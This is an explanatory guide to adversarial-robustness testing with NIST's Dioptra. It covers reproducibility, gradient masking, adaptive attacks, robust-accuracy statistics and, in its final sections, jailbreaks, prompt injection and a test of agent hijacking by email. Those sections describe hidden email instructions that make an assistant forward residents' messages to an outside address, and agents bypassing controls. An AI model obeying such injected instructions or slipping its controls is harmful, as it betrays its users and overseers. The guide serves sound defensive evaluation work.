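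Real differences are usually far smaller than in this example, but an attack can magnify them. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, so if rounding changes a pixel's gradient from 0.000000001 to −0.000000001, an attack with ε = 0.1 darkens that pixel by 0.1 instead of brightening it by 0.1. A pixel with a gradient so close to zero hardly affects the answer, so accuracy normally changes little. However, the effect can recur at every step of PGD and thousands of times during training.

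The PyTorch setting `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)` avoids operations whose results vary from run to run, and stops the job with an error if there is no alternative. Some operations on Nvidia cards also require the environment variable `CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG`. The job may run more slowly, and a different GPU model can still give slightly different results, so the tester should record the GPU model and driver version. An auditor will often have different hardware from the developer. SC Media reported in 2024 that NIST had officially tested Dioptra's architecture on an Nvidia DGX server with four GPUs, which is much more powerful than a typical laptop.

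A queue's name doesn't identify which worker image runs its jobs. Somebody could rebuild the `pytorch-cpu` worker with a newer version of PyTorch, and later jobs would still go to a queue called `pytorch-cpu`. For NIST's own images, the signature check that NIST describes prints a SHA-256 digest, which identifies an image more reliably than the tag 1.1.0. The tester should save that digest with the results so that the auditor can download exactly the same image.

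Custom workers need more care because each team builds its own. The tester should pin every package in `requirements.txt` to an exact version and give the auditor a copy of the finished image, because the list may omit packages that those packages install. Having a task write the installed versions to the job's log also helps. The installation itself comes from a template on NIST's `main` branch, which can change between two installations of version 1.1.0. The tool that creates the installation, cruft, records the template's commit in `.cruft.json`, which is also worth keeping.

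The test photographs are stored outside Dioptra, in a folder on the host machine, and NIST's *Add a Dataset* notes that workers can immediately use anything placed there. Dioptra records the path the tester entered as a parameter, but apparently not the contents of the file. If a colleague corrects 30 labels and saves the file under the same name, two jobs with identical records, one run before the change and one after, will have used different data.

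Mounting the folder as read-only stops jobs from changing the file, but not people with access to the host. A more reliable fix is to check the file's hash at the start of every job:

```python
import hashlib
from pathlib import Path
from dioptra import pyplugs

@pyplugs.register
def check_file(path: str, expected: str) -> str:
    found = hashlib.sha256(Path(path).read_bytes()).hexdigest()
    if found != expected:
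        raise ValueError(f"{path} has changed: {found}")
    return path
```

The expected hash is an entrypoint parameter, so Dioptra stores it with the job. Because `check_file` returns the path, the tester can connect its output to `load_data`, which then can't start until the check has passed. For a dataset of many files, a tool such as DVC, which *Design of a Scientific Data Analysis Support Platform* describes as version control for datasets, does the same thing with less effort.

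**Pretrained weights.** Many Python libraries download a model's weights the first time the code loads the model. The publisher may later replace or remove the file, and the snapshots of the task's code wouldn't show the change. The tester should download the weights once, put them in a folder that the workers can read, and check them with `check_file`. NIST's *Mount Data Volumes* gives pretrained models as a reason to add such a folder. This doesn't work for a model that a vendor hosts and can change without notice.

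### How often machine-learning results fail to repeat

Two studies cited in *Design of a Scientific Data Analysis Support Platform* suggest that missing records are a common problem in published research. Gundersen and colleagues (2018) found that few machine-learning papers document the specifics of how the researchers ran their experiments. Olorisade and colleagues (2017) found that researchers rarely list even the software packages they used and their versions.

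These studies are old, and large conferences have since introduced reproducibility checklists for authors, so practice may have improved. The studies also measured how well results were documented, not what share would fail in a rerun, and a badly documented result can still be correct.

A platform like Dioptra would have prevented some of these failures. It stores parameter values automatically, so nobody has to remember which ε produced which figure. It would only partly have solved the problem of package versions, for the reasons given above. The paper also lists researchers' frequent failure to publish code and data as a cause. Dioptra would have kept the code organized, but the researchers would still have had to share it, and Dioptra would not have recorded the data.

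A repeated test can give the same wrong result every time. If 200 of the 1,000 test photographs were also in the training set, the sign reader's clean accuracy would probably be too high, and every rerun would reproduce it. The auditor would have to compare the two sets of photographs or test the model on new ones to find the mistake.

### An auditor's rerun: 62% and 59%

The developer's 62% comes from an attack with PGD on 1,000 photographs, starting from a random point near each original. The auditor imports the code, runs the job on another server and gets 59%. The model therefore got 620 photographs right in the first run and 590 in the second. The auditor can look for the cause in this order, starting with checks that take minutes:

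1. **The claimed figure.** Find 62% in the original job's log and metrics. The client normally returns only the latest value of a metric, so look at its history too.
2. **The settings.** Compare ε, the step size, the number of steps, the seed and the file paths. A run with 10 steps instead of 40 is a weaker attack and would usually give the developer a higher score.
3. **The code and files.** Compare the commit IDs and the hashes of the photographs and the model.
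4. **Clean accuracy.** Run the job at ε = 0. If the developer got 96% and the auditor gets 93%, the attack isn't the cause, and the auditor should look at the model, the photographs or the way the code loads them.
5. **The saved attacked photographs.** Score the developer's own attacked photographs on the auditor's server. If the result is 62%, the model and the scoring work the same way on both machines, so the difference arose while the attack was making the photographs. If it is 59%, the cause is more likely in the model or the scoring.
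6. **The worker and hardware.** Compare the image digests, package versions and GPU models.
7. **Chance.** Run the job twice with the same seed, then with several new ones.

The first check matters because the record isn't tamper-proof. The Python client lets a user add a metric with any date to a job, add log messages, or delete the job altogether. Dioptra's server may reject some of these changes once a job has finished, but the client code doesn't, and every user of version 1.1.0 has full permissions. A developer could run a test with ten different seeds, delete the nine jobs with lower scores and present the highest, so an auditor has good reason to rerun a job instead of only reading its record.

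In this example, the settings, code and files all match, but the developer never recorded a seed. Clean accuracy is 96% on both machines, and the model scores 62% on the developer's saved photographs when run on the auditor's server. The gap must come from the attack, most likely from its random starting points.

The auditor repeats the run with five new seeds. If the results range from 58% to 63%, the developer's 62% is an ordinary result, though the developer should have reported the range. If they all fall between 58.5% and 59.5%, chance probably doesn't explain the 62%. The auditor should then ask for the other jobs in the experiment and look again for a difference in software or hardware. Testing only 1,000 photographs adds uncertainty, but that can't explain the gap because both runs used the same photographs.

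It also helps to compare the two runs photograph by photograph. Suppose the model got 40 photographs right in the developer's run but wrong in the auditor's, and 10 the other way round. That leaves 580 it got right in both, so its combined robust accuracy is 58%, lower than either result. An attacker can also try several starting points and keep whichever works, so the auditor doesn't have to decide whether 62% or 59% is correct.

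Whether the gap matters depends first on the decision. If the contract requires 50%, the model passes on any of these figures. If it requires 60%, the developer's run passes but the auditor's fails, so the auditor should report 58% and explain how the runs differed. The gap also matters if the buyer is comparing the model with a rival that scored 60% under the same attack.

A much smaller gap can matter when nothing should have varied. If both sides used the same seed, image, files and type of GPU, with deterministic operations switched on, a difference of even one photograph means that the two set-ups differ somewhere. The mismatch may be harmless in this job but have a large effect in the next, so it is worth finding before the auditor relies on the other results.

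An auditor who reruns many jobs should also check whether the results tend to fall above or below the developer's figures. If the gaps are due to chance, about as many reruns should come out higher as lower. If 18 of 20 come out lower, the developer has probably been reporting its best runs, even if no single gap is larger than three points.

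## Judging whether a robustness result can be trusted

An auditor can rerun a Dioptra job to confirm that a sign-reading model scored 62% under attack, but the rerun won't show whether the attack was strong enough. Suppose the tester set projected gradient descent (PGD) to 10 steps when it needed 500. Dioptra records the 10-step setting, so the auditor repeats it and also gets 62%. An attacker who runs all 500 steps might lower the score to 5%.

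One attacked photograph that fools the model proves a weakness, but one that the model still gets right shows only that the attacks tried didn't work on it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the same asymmetry for defences, where an attacker needs one way through and the defender has to show that there is none.

A mathematical proof that no change within ε alters the label would establish that a robustness result can be trusted. Some defences come with such a proof, but neural networks are difficult to analyse in theory, as Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018). For most models, the reader of a test report has to judge the attacks instead.

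### Attacks that stop too early

An attack such as PGD needs to run until further steps no longer help. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps, but designers of defences have often used far fewer. One defence in their study, stochastic activation pruning, switches off parts of the network at random, and its designers had tested it with a single step. Athalye and colleagues took many steps and, at each step, averaged the gradient over ten random versions of the network. Accuracy fell to 0% at ε = 0.031, a change of about 8 brightness levels out of 256.

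Restarting the attack from other random points also makes it stronger. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues write in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that repeating an attack can often reduce accuracy by 10% or more.

Testers can check for this fault by doubling the number of steps. If accuracy is 62% after 40 steps, 51% after 80 and 50% after 160, the 40-step attack stopped too early. If accuracy doesn't change, more steps won't help, but the attack may be stuck for another reason.

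### Defences that hide the gradient

White-box attacks follow the gradient, so a defence can defeat them by making the gradient useless, even if the model is still as easy to fool as before. Researchers call this gradient masking. It happens when a defence rounds the pixel values, when it makes random choices that change the gradient each time, or when the computation is so long that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control.

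Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven masked the gradient, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partly, under the conditions the designers had set.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" attacked defences mainly by running them normally but replacing any operation without a useful gradient with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For defences that used randomness, it averaged the gradient over many random draws.

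Thermometer encoding shows how misleading masked gradients can be. It turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it reached 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a public set of small colour photographs in ten classes, under an attack its designers wrote for it. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%, so adding the encoding had made the model less robust.

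In the designers' own tests, adversarial images made using a different model lowered accuracy to 67%. An attacker who knew nothing about the model's weights therefore did more damage than one who knew them fully, which was a warning that the robustness result might not be reliable.

The table shows this and three other collapses, all at ε of about 0.031. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the defence in the last row, and Athalye and colleagues attacked the others.

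| Defence | What it does | Accuracy reported by its designers | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | Turns pixel values into rows of ones and zeros | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | Varies the image's size and border | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Redraws the image to look more like the training images | 46% | 9% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | Keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of the network | 50% | 0.16% |

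### Attacks that don't fit the defence

An adaptive attack is designed to beat a particular defence, using knowledge of how it works. Few defence designers tried such attacks before 2018, but by 2020 nearly all of them did. To see whether this had solved the problem, Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from three leading conferences, chosen to cover a range of ideas. They lowered the accuracy of every one substantially below the published figure. All but one of the design teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other didn't reply.

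The original tests of k-Winners-Take-All used attacks of only 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues first tried PGD with 400 steps, which didn't work reliably either. They then plotted the loss near a few images and saw that it jumped between flat levels, so the gradient at any one point was a poor guide to the loss nearby. Their final attack averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image and needed only 100 steps to succeed.

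Another defence, published as "The Odds are Odd", adds noise to an image and rejects the image if the model's scores change too much. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. It catches PGD easily because PGD pushes the model to an unusually high confidence in the wrong label. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until the model's scores matched those for an ordinary image of another class. When they also made the altered images withstand noise, the defence caught none of them.

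"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" concludes that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defence needs its own. This limits what a large test grid can achieve. Dioptra makes it easy to run five standard attacks against four defences, but if none of the five suits a defence, the grid will show that defence as robust in every cell. Somebody has to study the defence, write an attack for it and register that attack as another plugin task.

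It helps if the person attacking a defence didn't design it. Kurakin and colleagues organised a competition in 2017 that ran every team's attacks against every team's defences on 5,000 secret images. They argue that even a whole suite of attacks isn't a sufficient test if the defence's designer prepared the attacks in advance. The winning defence removed noise from images before classifying them. It did well against attackers who couldn't examine it, but they note that defences of this kind have failed against attackers who knew about them. A defence can therefore deserve different scores depending on how much the threat model assumes the attacker knows.

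### Faults in the attack software

A well-chosen attack can still be weak because of its code. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine image classifiers. The implementations came from six public libraries and the attacks' inventors. The paper reports 815 experiments, although its breakdown adds up to 650. Every attack was limited to 2,000 passes through the model per image, so none could win by computing for longer.

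The optimality score compares each attack with the best result of all the attacks combined. For each image, that best result is the smallest change with which any attack fooled the model. An attack that always found a change that small would score 100%.

The APGD attack is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size. On CIFAR-10, with changes measured by their sum over all pixels, the inventors' code scored 90.9% and the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) scored 26%. ART's version started from five random points by default, compared with one for the inventors' code, and the extra starts used up the budget before the attack could look for smaller changes. The gap was narrower when Cinà and colleagues measured the largest change to any pixel, as ε does, with 97.5% for the inventors' code and 77.5% for ART's.

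This matters to Dioptra's users because both of its default workers include ART. But a tester who fixes ε and lets all five starts finish should lose much less than these scores suggest, and might gain from the extra starts. ART's developers may also have changed the code since the study.

The inventors' code can do worse than a library's version. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, it scored only 39.1% when changes were measured by the largest change to any pixel. The version in a library called AdvLib, which maximises a different loss, scored 97%. Running the same attack from two libraries is an easy way to catch such problems. If one version fools the model on many more photographs than the other, something is wrong with the weaker version or its settings.

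*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) draws on the same experiments, so it isn't independent evidence. The researchers name three recurring faults in published evaluations of attacks: they use different models and measures, they rewrite attack code without checking it against the original, and they give attacks unequal computing budgets. The researchers warn against relying on ready-made attacks without validating them, especially when a regulator or a safety decision depends on the result.

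### Worst-case and average accuracy

Suppose a tester runs attacks A and B on the same 1,000 photographs. The model gets 620 right under A, 300 under B and 240 under both.

| | Right under B | Wrong under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right under A | 240 | 380 | 620 |
| Wrong under A | 60 | 320 | 380 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Robust accuracy is 24%, the share of photographs that withstood both A and B. Athalye and colleagues recommend this approach, which counts the best attack for each image. An attacker who knows the model can try both attacks on each photograph and keep whichever works. Averaging the two scores, 62% and 30%, gives 46%, which is the accuracy against an attacker who picks between A and B at random. The lower score, 30%, is also too high because it includes 60 photographs that withstood B but not A.

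A reader can't work out robust accuracy from the two separate scores. With 620 and 300 photographs right, the number right under both could be anything from 0 to 300, so robust accuracy could be between 0% and 30%. The tester has to save a right-or-wrong result for every photograph. The `evaluate` function in the earlier Dioptra example returns only the share correct, so it would need an extra output that lists these results, saved as an artifact. A later job could then combine the lists.

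The vandal with the printed patch is a weaker attacker because they don't know which patch will work on which car. The 30% under the better single attack is closer to the real risk from that vandal, but a good report includes both figures.

### The margin of error

With 1,000 photographs, the usual 95% interval for a score of 24% is:

1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76 / 1,000) ≈ 0.026

This is about 2.6 percentage points either way, or 21.4% to 26.6%. It is less obvious which kind of accuracy the interval refers to. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes two kinds. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of test items. Generalised accuracy is performance on all the items that could have been in the set, such as every photograph of a road sign taken under similar conditions.

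If the model and the attack make no random choices, the benchmark accuracy in the example is exactly 24%, because testing the same photographs again gives the same 240 correct classifications. If the attack starts from random points, the result varies between runs, but usually by less than 2.6 points. The interval applies to generalised accuracy, because the tester might by chance have picked 1,000 photographs that were easier or harder than usual.

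NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, likewise reports that for language models, the simple formula gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalised accuracy. It also notes that two models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not in generalised accuracy. So checking whether a model meets a contract's 20% requirement on a named set of photographs takes a different calculation from estimating how it will perform on the roads.

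AI 800-3 also recommends considering generalised linear mixed models, which estimate each test item's difficulty and each model's ability. They can narrow the interval and help identify faulty test items, but they require more assumptions about the data. Keller and colleagues tried them on 22 language models and three sets of questions, but did not test them on attacked images. The distinction between the two kinds of accuracy still applies to robustness tests, though the gain in precision may not.

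The simple formula treats the photographs as independent. If the 1,000 photographs show only 100 signs, ten times each, and the model tends to get all ten right or all ten wrong, the test provides little more information than 100 photographs of different signs would, and the interval widens to about 8.4 points either way.

The confidence interval doesn't account for attacks that nobody ran. If a new attack fools the model on half of the 240 photographs it still classified correctly under attacks A and B, robust accuracy drops to 12%, below the interval's lower bound of 21.4%. Testing 10,000 photographs instead of 1,000 would narrow the interval to plus or minus 0.8 points, but it wouldn't make the attacks any stronger.

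### From the test to the road

Kurakin and colleagues call an attack digital when the attacker chooses the exact numbers that reach the model, and physical when a camera or microphone comes in between. Angle, distance and light then change the input, so the attacker has less control over it. A digital attack may do less damage on a real road than in a test. But a physical attacker can make changes that a digital test with a small ε excludes, such as covering part of a sign. Kurakin and colleagues note that models trained to resist small changes to every pixel may fail when someone changes the background a lot. A model's score under faint noise therefore doesn't set an upper or lower limit on its score under printed patches.

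Dioptra works on image files, so it can score a printed patch only from photographs of the patch on a real sign.

The model is also only one part of a car. Suppose the car takes 20 photographs as it approaches a stop sign and stops if the model reads "stop" in at least five. Under the patch, the model reads 41% of photographs correctly. If its errors were independent, the car would stop at about 96% of the signs. If the patch fooled the model either in all 20 photographs of a sign or in none, the car would stop at only 41%. The real figure is probably between these, because the same patch is in every photograph. Only a test on sequences of photographs can measure that figure.

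The complete system can also be easier to attack than the model alone. Before the model can read a sign, another program may have to find it in the camera image. An attacker who makes that program miss the sign doesn't have to fool the model, so high robust accuracy in the model would not prevent this attack.

### A checklist for a robustness report

The table lists symptoms readers can look for in someone else's report. Several come from Athalye and colleagues, who warn that these symptoms may not reveal every masked gradient.

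| Symptom | Likely fault | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The report says "robust" without ε or the attacker's knowledge | No claim that anyone can test | A statement such as "24% at ε = 0.03 on these photographs, weights known" |
| Accuracy is still falling when the number of steps doubles, or the number is missing | Attack stopped too early | Accuracy at increasing numbers of steps, with several random starts |
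| A one-step attack does more damage than PGD | Masked gradient, or PGD set up wrongly | A smooth approximation of the defence, and a check of the step size |
| A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one | Masked gradient | An adaptive attack |
| Random noise fools the model where PGD at the same ε doesn't | Masked gradient | An adaptive attack |
| Accuracy hardly falls as ε grows, or stays high at a huge ε | Failing attack | Accuracy across a range of ε |
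| All the attacks are older than the defence, or the tester left the defence out when computing the gradient | Attack not adapted to the defence | An attack on the complete defence, by someone independent |
| The report names no library version, or a model without any defence also survives | Faulty attack code | The same attack from a second library, tried on an undefended model |
| The same photograph gets different labels when nobody has changed it | A random defence that fails by chance | Results over many repeated tries per photograph |
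| The report gives an average, or only one score per attack | Worst case missing | The share right under every attack |
| There is no number of photographs, or the report ranks models by a one-point gap | Uncertainty ignored | An interval, and whether it refers to the fixed set or to similar photographs |
| All the attacks are digital and on the model alone | Gap between test and use | Photographs of real objects, and a test of the whole system |

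The number of tries an attacker gets can affect a robustness result. Tramèr and colleagues found that one random defence mislabelled unaltered test images 5% to 10% of the time. At 5%, an attacker who submits the same image 14 times has a better than even chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

To see the checklist at work, take a vendor who claims that its sign reader is "80% robust" and supplies these invented figures:

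| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 94% |
| Fast gradient sign method, ε = 0.03 | 71% |
| PGD with 10 steps, ε = 0.03 | 80% |
| Images made on another model, ε = 0.03 | 66% |
| PGD with 10 steps, ε = 0.5 | 35% |

The 80% can't be right, because the one-step attack and the images made on another model both did more damage at the same ε. Robust accuracy is at most 66%. The last row also shows that PGD isn't working. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so at ε = 0.5 an attacker can turn every photograph into the same plain grey. A deterministic model would then give every photograph the same label and, with ten equally common signs, be right 10% of the time. A working attack would therefore reduce accuracy to 10% or lower.

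The buyer shouldn't conclude that the model is bad, since the same figures could come from a poor test of a decent model. The sensible response is to ask the vendor to test the model with an adaptive attack before discussing the score further.

A report can also pass every check and still be wrong. Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear warning signs in the published evaluation of "The Odds are Odd", partly because it gave so few figures, but their attack defeated the defence completely.

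### The value of an imperfect test

Standard attacks are still useful despite these failures, because when a weak attack gives a wrong score, it nearly always makes the model look too robust. A low score is therefore reliable if the attacked images are valid and the scoring is correct. A buyer who needs a score of 60% and measures 24% can reject the model, since a better attack would not change that decision.

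Athalye and colleagues also failed to reduce the claims for two of the nine defences from 2018, both forms of adversarial training. They noted that the designers of the better known one, Madry and colleagues, had already run all the checks for masked gradients. Its accuracy of 47% was much lower than the 80% for thermometer encoding, but it held up. This is good evidence that careful testing can separate defences that work from those that don't.

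Ranking two models by robustness is fair only if the attack works equally well on both. That is plausible for two versions of the same design with the same type of defence, but doubtful when only one model preprocesses its images. On the published figures, thermometer encoding would have beaten plain adversarial training by 80% to 47%, but under the stronger attack it lost by 30% to 47%.

Testing both models on the same photographs makes a fair comparison more precise. Suppose model X gets 240 of 1,000 photographs right under attack and model Y gets 270. If Y is right on 50 that X misses, and X is right on 20 that Y misses, the difference is 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 points either way, so Y is probably better on similar photographs. If those counts were instead 250 and 220, the difference would still be 3 points, but the interval would be about 4.2 points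 either way, and the two models might well be equally accurate under attack.

There is a stronger case for relying on robustness results in regression testing, which means repeating a test after each update to see whether anything got worse. The developer compares a model with its own previous version, so many of the attack's weaknesses affect both results in the same way. If robust accuracy falls from 24% to 9% after retraining, the developer has a reason to hold back the update, even if a better attack would have given 12% and 3%. Dioptra suits this well because the developer can resubmit the same entrypoint with the new model's path.

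A rise in the robustness score after an update needs more care to interpret. If the score goes from 24% to 60%, the new version may be more robust, or someone may have added a preprocessing step that masks the gradient. The developer also has to generate new attacked images against the new model, because images saved from the old version only test whether the attack transfers. Tramèr and colleagues found that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time.

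Dioptra's standard attacks are useful for rejecting weak models, catching bad updates and, with some care, ranking similar models. Passing them is poor grounds for accepting a model that a determined attacker will study. A buyer who faces such an attacker and has money left after the first round of tests will probably learn more by paying an independent specialist to attack the defence than by running twice as many standard tests.

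## Testing language models and other generative models

Dioptra can test language models, but a tester has to build more of the test than for an image classifier. NIST uses attacks on predictive AI to introduce the platform, and its two listed sample experiments are for vision and audio models. It directs new users to a Hello World tutorial and an intermediate tutorial on complex workflows and artifacts, but doesn't advertise a language-model example.

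NIST's sample name for a custom worker is "My NLP Worker" (NLP stands for natural language processing), a small sign that it expects people to work with text. NCCoE's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists a chatbot project that studies the vulnerabilities of generative AI, but doesn't connect the project to Dioptra. The GitHub repository may have newer examples, so it is worth searching before writing a test from scratch.

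### Local and remote models

Digital Watch's *NIST unveils AI model risk test tool* reports that Dioptra works only with models that people can download and run themselves, such as Meta's Llama family, and not with models that users reach through a company's API, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. The claim seems to come from a July 2024 TechCrunch article, which applied it only to how Dioptra works "out-of-the-box" and only for the time being.

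With those qualifications, the claim is still roughly right about what Dioptra comes with. The default workers contain tools for running models locally, and NIST doesn't mention a ready-made connection to any commercial model in its description of version 1.1.0. But the claim is almost certainly wrong about what Dioptra can do, because Dioptra runs Python code, and a Python function can send a prompt over the internet and return the answer. NIST's *Create a Custom Worker Container* explains how to add missing Python packages, which could include a model provider's own. This is an inference from Dioptra's design, since NIST doesn't document such a test.

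The simplest case is a model with open weights running on the tester's own hardware. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 GB and fits on one large graphics card, while a model with 70 billion needs about 140 GB and several cards. The tester will probably need a custom worker, because the default one has PyTorch but may lack the packages that load language models. Keeping the model running in a separate local server and having the plugin tasks send it prompts is more efficient than loading the model at the start of every job.

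A plugin task can call a remote model in much the same way, but the tester has less control. The provider may update the model without changing its name, so an auditor might not be able to repeat the test a month later. The tester should save every answer as an artifact, with the date and the most exact version name available. The result also reflects the whole service, including any filters around the model.

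Remote services require a secret key, which the tester shouldn't declare as an entrypoint parameter because Dioptra stores parameters with the job. Keeping the key in the worker's configuration is safer, but other users' jobs on that worker could still read it, so it should have a spending limit.

Attacks that follow the gradient need the weights, so the press claim is entirely true of them. An attacker can change a pixel by 0.01 but can't change a word by such a small amount, so gradient attacks on text use the weights to estimate which substitutions would make the desired answer more likely, then try the promising ones. The pixel attacks in ART don't do this, so the tester has to supply other attack code. Someone with only remote access to a closed model can run such an attack on an open model and see whether the resulting text also works on the closed one.

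### Grading text

The `evaluate` function for the sign reader compares the model's label with the correct one. If a driver asks a language model what to do at a stop sign, "Stop", "Come to a complete halt at the line" and "You have to stop here" are all correct answers, but `evaluate` would mark at most one of them as correct. Testing generated text requires a grader, which can be a rule in code, a person or another language model.

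Grading answers with fixed rules costs little and gives the same result every time, but rules miss a lot. A rule that counts any answer containing "I can't help with that" as a refusal will be wrong when the model says this and then helps anyway. Human graders understand such answers but are slow and expensive. Language models are fast and handle varied wording, but they have the same kinds of weakness as the models under test. If an answer repeats an attacker's text, that text may mislead the grading model too.

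Small grading errors matter most when successful attacks are rare. Suppose an attack succeeds in 20 of 1,000 answers. A grader that detects 90% of the successes but also flags 3% of the other 980 answers will flag 18 real successes and about 29 false ones, so the measured success rate will be 4.7% instead of 2%.

The tester can correct for this if people have graded a sample of the answers and measured the grader's two error rates:

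(share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate) = (0.047 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) ≈ 0.02

The sample has to include answers that the grader didn't flag. Otherwise, nobody will find out how many successes it missed.

Language models also usually generate answers partly at random. At each step, the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws one, so the same prompt can fail in one run and succeed in the next. A temperature setting controls how much the answers vary, and at zero the software always takes the most likely token. Setting it to zero makes a local test easier to repeat, but if the product runs at a higher temperature, the test misses answers that real users would get.

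A model that refuses every request resists every attempt at misuse, so a security score needs to be paired with a measure of usefulness. The share of ordinary requests that the model handles well is the equivalent of clean accuracy.

Image generators raise the same problems. There is no single correct picture of a stop sign, and each random seed produces a different image. If the tester uses an image classifier to grade the pictures, that classifier may itself be vulnerable to evasion attacks.

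### Attacks on generative models and agents

NIST's 2025 taxonomy treats generative AI separately from predictive AI. Both parts cover poisoning and privacy attacks, but the generative part adds attacks through prompts and another goal for the attacker, which is to get a model to do something its developer tried to prevent.

A jailbreak is a prompt that lets a user get around a model's safety rules. In direct prompt injection, a user types instructions that override those of the company running the application, for example to make a shop's chatbot reveal its confidential instructions. In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in an email, web page or document, and the model follows them when it reads the text for the user.

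Jailbreaks and prompt injection are hard to distinguish. Cisco originally classified them separately, but its *Evolving With Agentic Risk* explains that the company has merged them because the distinction was difficult to apply, and that five researchers would probably classify the hardest cases differently. A test report is clearer if it specifies who the attacker is, where the attacker's text enters the system and what counts as success.

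Indirect injection is more dangerous when the model is an agent that can send messages, run programs or spend money. FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices* describes agent hijacking as an attack in which an agent takes in data containing malicious instructions meant to make it do something harmful. NIST's request for information on agent security (Federal Register, 2026) lists indirect prompt injection and data poisoning among the risks specific to agents.

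NIST says the index of attacks on agents in the November 2026 draft by Hamin and colleagues allows "fine-grain referencing", so a test report could cite the exact entry for the attack tested, along with the draft's date.

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) also attempts a complete list. It argues that existing frameworks, including NIST's, each cover only part of the problem, and it adds threats such as collusion between agents. Cisco has a commercial interest in presenting its own list as more complete, but a tester can still use it to check for attacks missing from a test plan.

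These attacks have no natural equivalent of ε. A hidden instruction can be one line or a whole page, and a limit on its length is a poor indicator of how damaging it is. The number of attempts is usually a better measure of the attacker's effort.

### A prompt-injection test in Dioptra

Suppose a town's road department has an AI assistant that reads residents' emails about damaged signs and forwards them to the right repair crew. An attacker sends an email with a hidden instruction to forward another resident's message to an outside address. The department wants to know how often this attack works and whether a filter that looks for suspicious instructions helps.

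The tester prepares 100 emails with hidden instructions and 100 ordinary ones. The task graph below is illustrative, and the tester would have to write the three tasks in it:

```yaml
cases:
  load_cases:
    path: $case_file
runs:
  run_assistant:
    cases: $cases
    model_name: $model_name
    defence: $defence
    attempts: $attempts
results:
  check_forwarding:
    runs: $runs
```

`load_cases` reads the emails from a file. `run_assistant` gives each one to the assistant the chosen number of times, with or without the filter, and starts every attempt with a fresh mailbox. The mailbox and the function for sending messages are both fake, and the function only records what the assistant tried to send. `check_forwarding` looks for the outside address in that record. This test doesn't need a language model as a grader because it checks an action rather than the wording of an answer. The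 `check_forwarding` task can also check whether each ordinary email went to the right crew.

The artifact task graph should save all the conversations so that a person can see why an attack worked. The file of emails also needs a hash check, because the attacks are part of the data.

The department runs one job without the filter and one with it. With 50 attempts for each email that contains a hidden instruction and five for each ordinary email, the two jobs need 11,000 attempts. If each attempt takes ten seconds, the jobs would take about 31 hours running one attempt at a time, or about three hours running ten at a time. At 3,000 tokens per attempt and $5 per million tokens, they would cost $165.

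These invented results show the figures that the department should report:

| Measure | No filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in which the hidden instruction worked | 18% | 2% |
| Attack emails that worked at least once in 50 attempts | 71 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Ordinary emails that reached the right crew | 94% | 81% |

The filter blocks most of the attacks, but it also misroutes many more ordinary emails. The department has to decide whether those extra errors are acceptable.

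A test like this should never use a real mailbox, because a successful attack would send real messages. An agent that can run programs also needs its own sandbox, a closed environment separate from the Dioptra worker, because workers can reach Dioptra's storage. In 2026, NIST and two other US agencies issued voluntary practices for frontier model developers to follow when agents bypass their controls during training or testing. A small team can also follow the agencies' recommendations, which, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, are to watch for unexpected activity, shut down undesired behaviour and confirm containment before agents resume work.

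### Counting the attempts

An attack that works 2% of the time sounds weak, but an attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

So the attacker succeeds about 64% of the time, and 35 attempts are enough for a better than even chance.

Attempts on the same email usually aren't independent. If 2% of the emails always worked and the rest never did, the average would still be 2%, but repeating an attempt wouldn't help the attacker. In the road department's test, about 64 emails would have worked at least once if the attempts had been independent, each with a 2% chance of success. Only 30 did, so some emails were much more effective than others. An attacker who finds one of those can keep using it, so the tester has to save the results for each email as well as the average.

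NIST's AI centre found a similar pattern in its own hijacking tests. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), it reported that repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. Repetition helped the attacker, but much less than it would have if every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success. In that case, five attempts would have raised the rate to almost 99%.

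The right number of attempts depends on the threat. If the department blocks a sender after five suspicious emails, an attacker with a 2% chance per attempt has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. If an attacker hides the instruction on a single web page that 10,000 people's assistants read, a 2% success rate means about 200 hijacked assistants.

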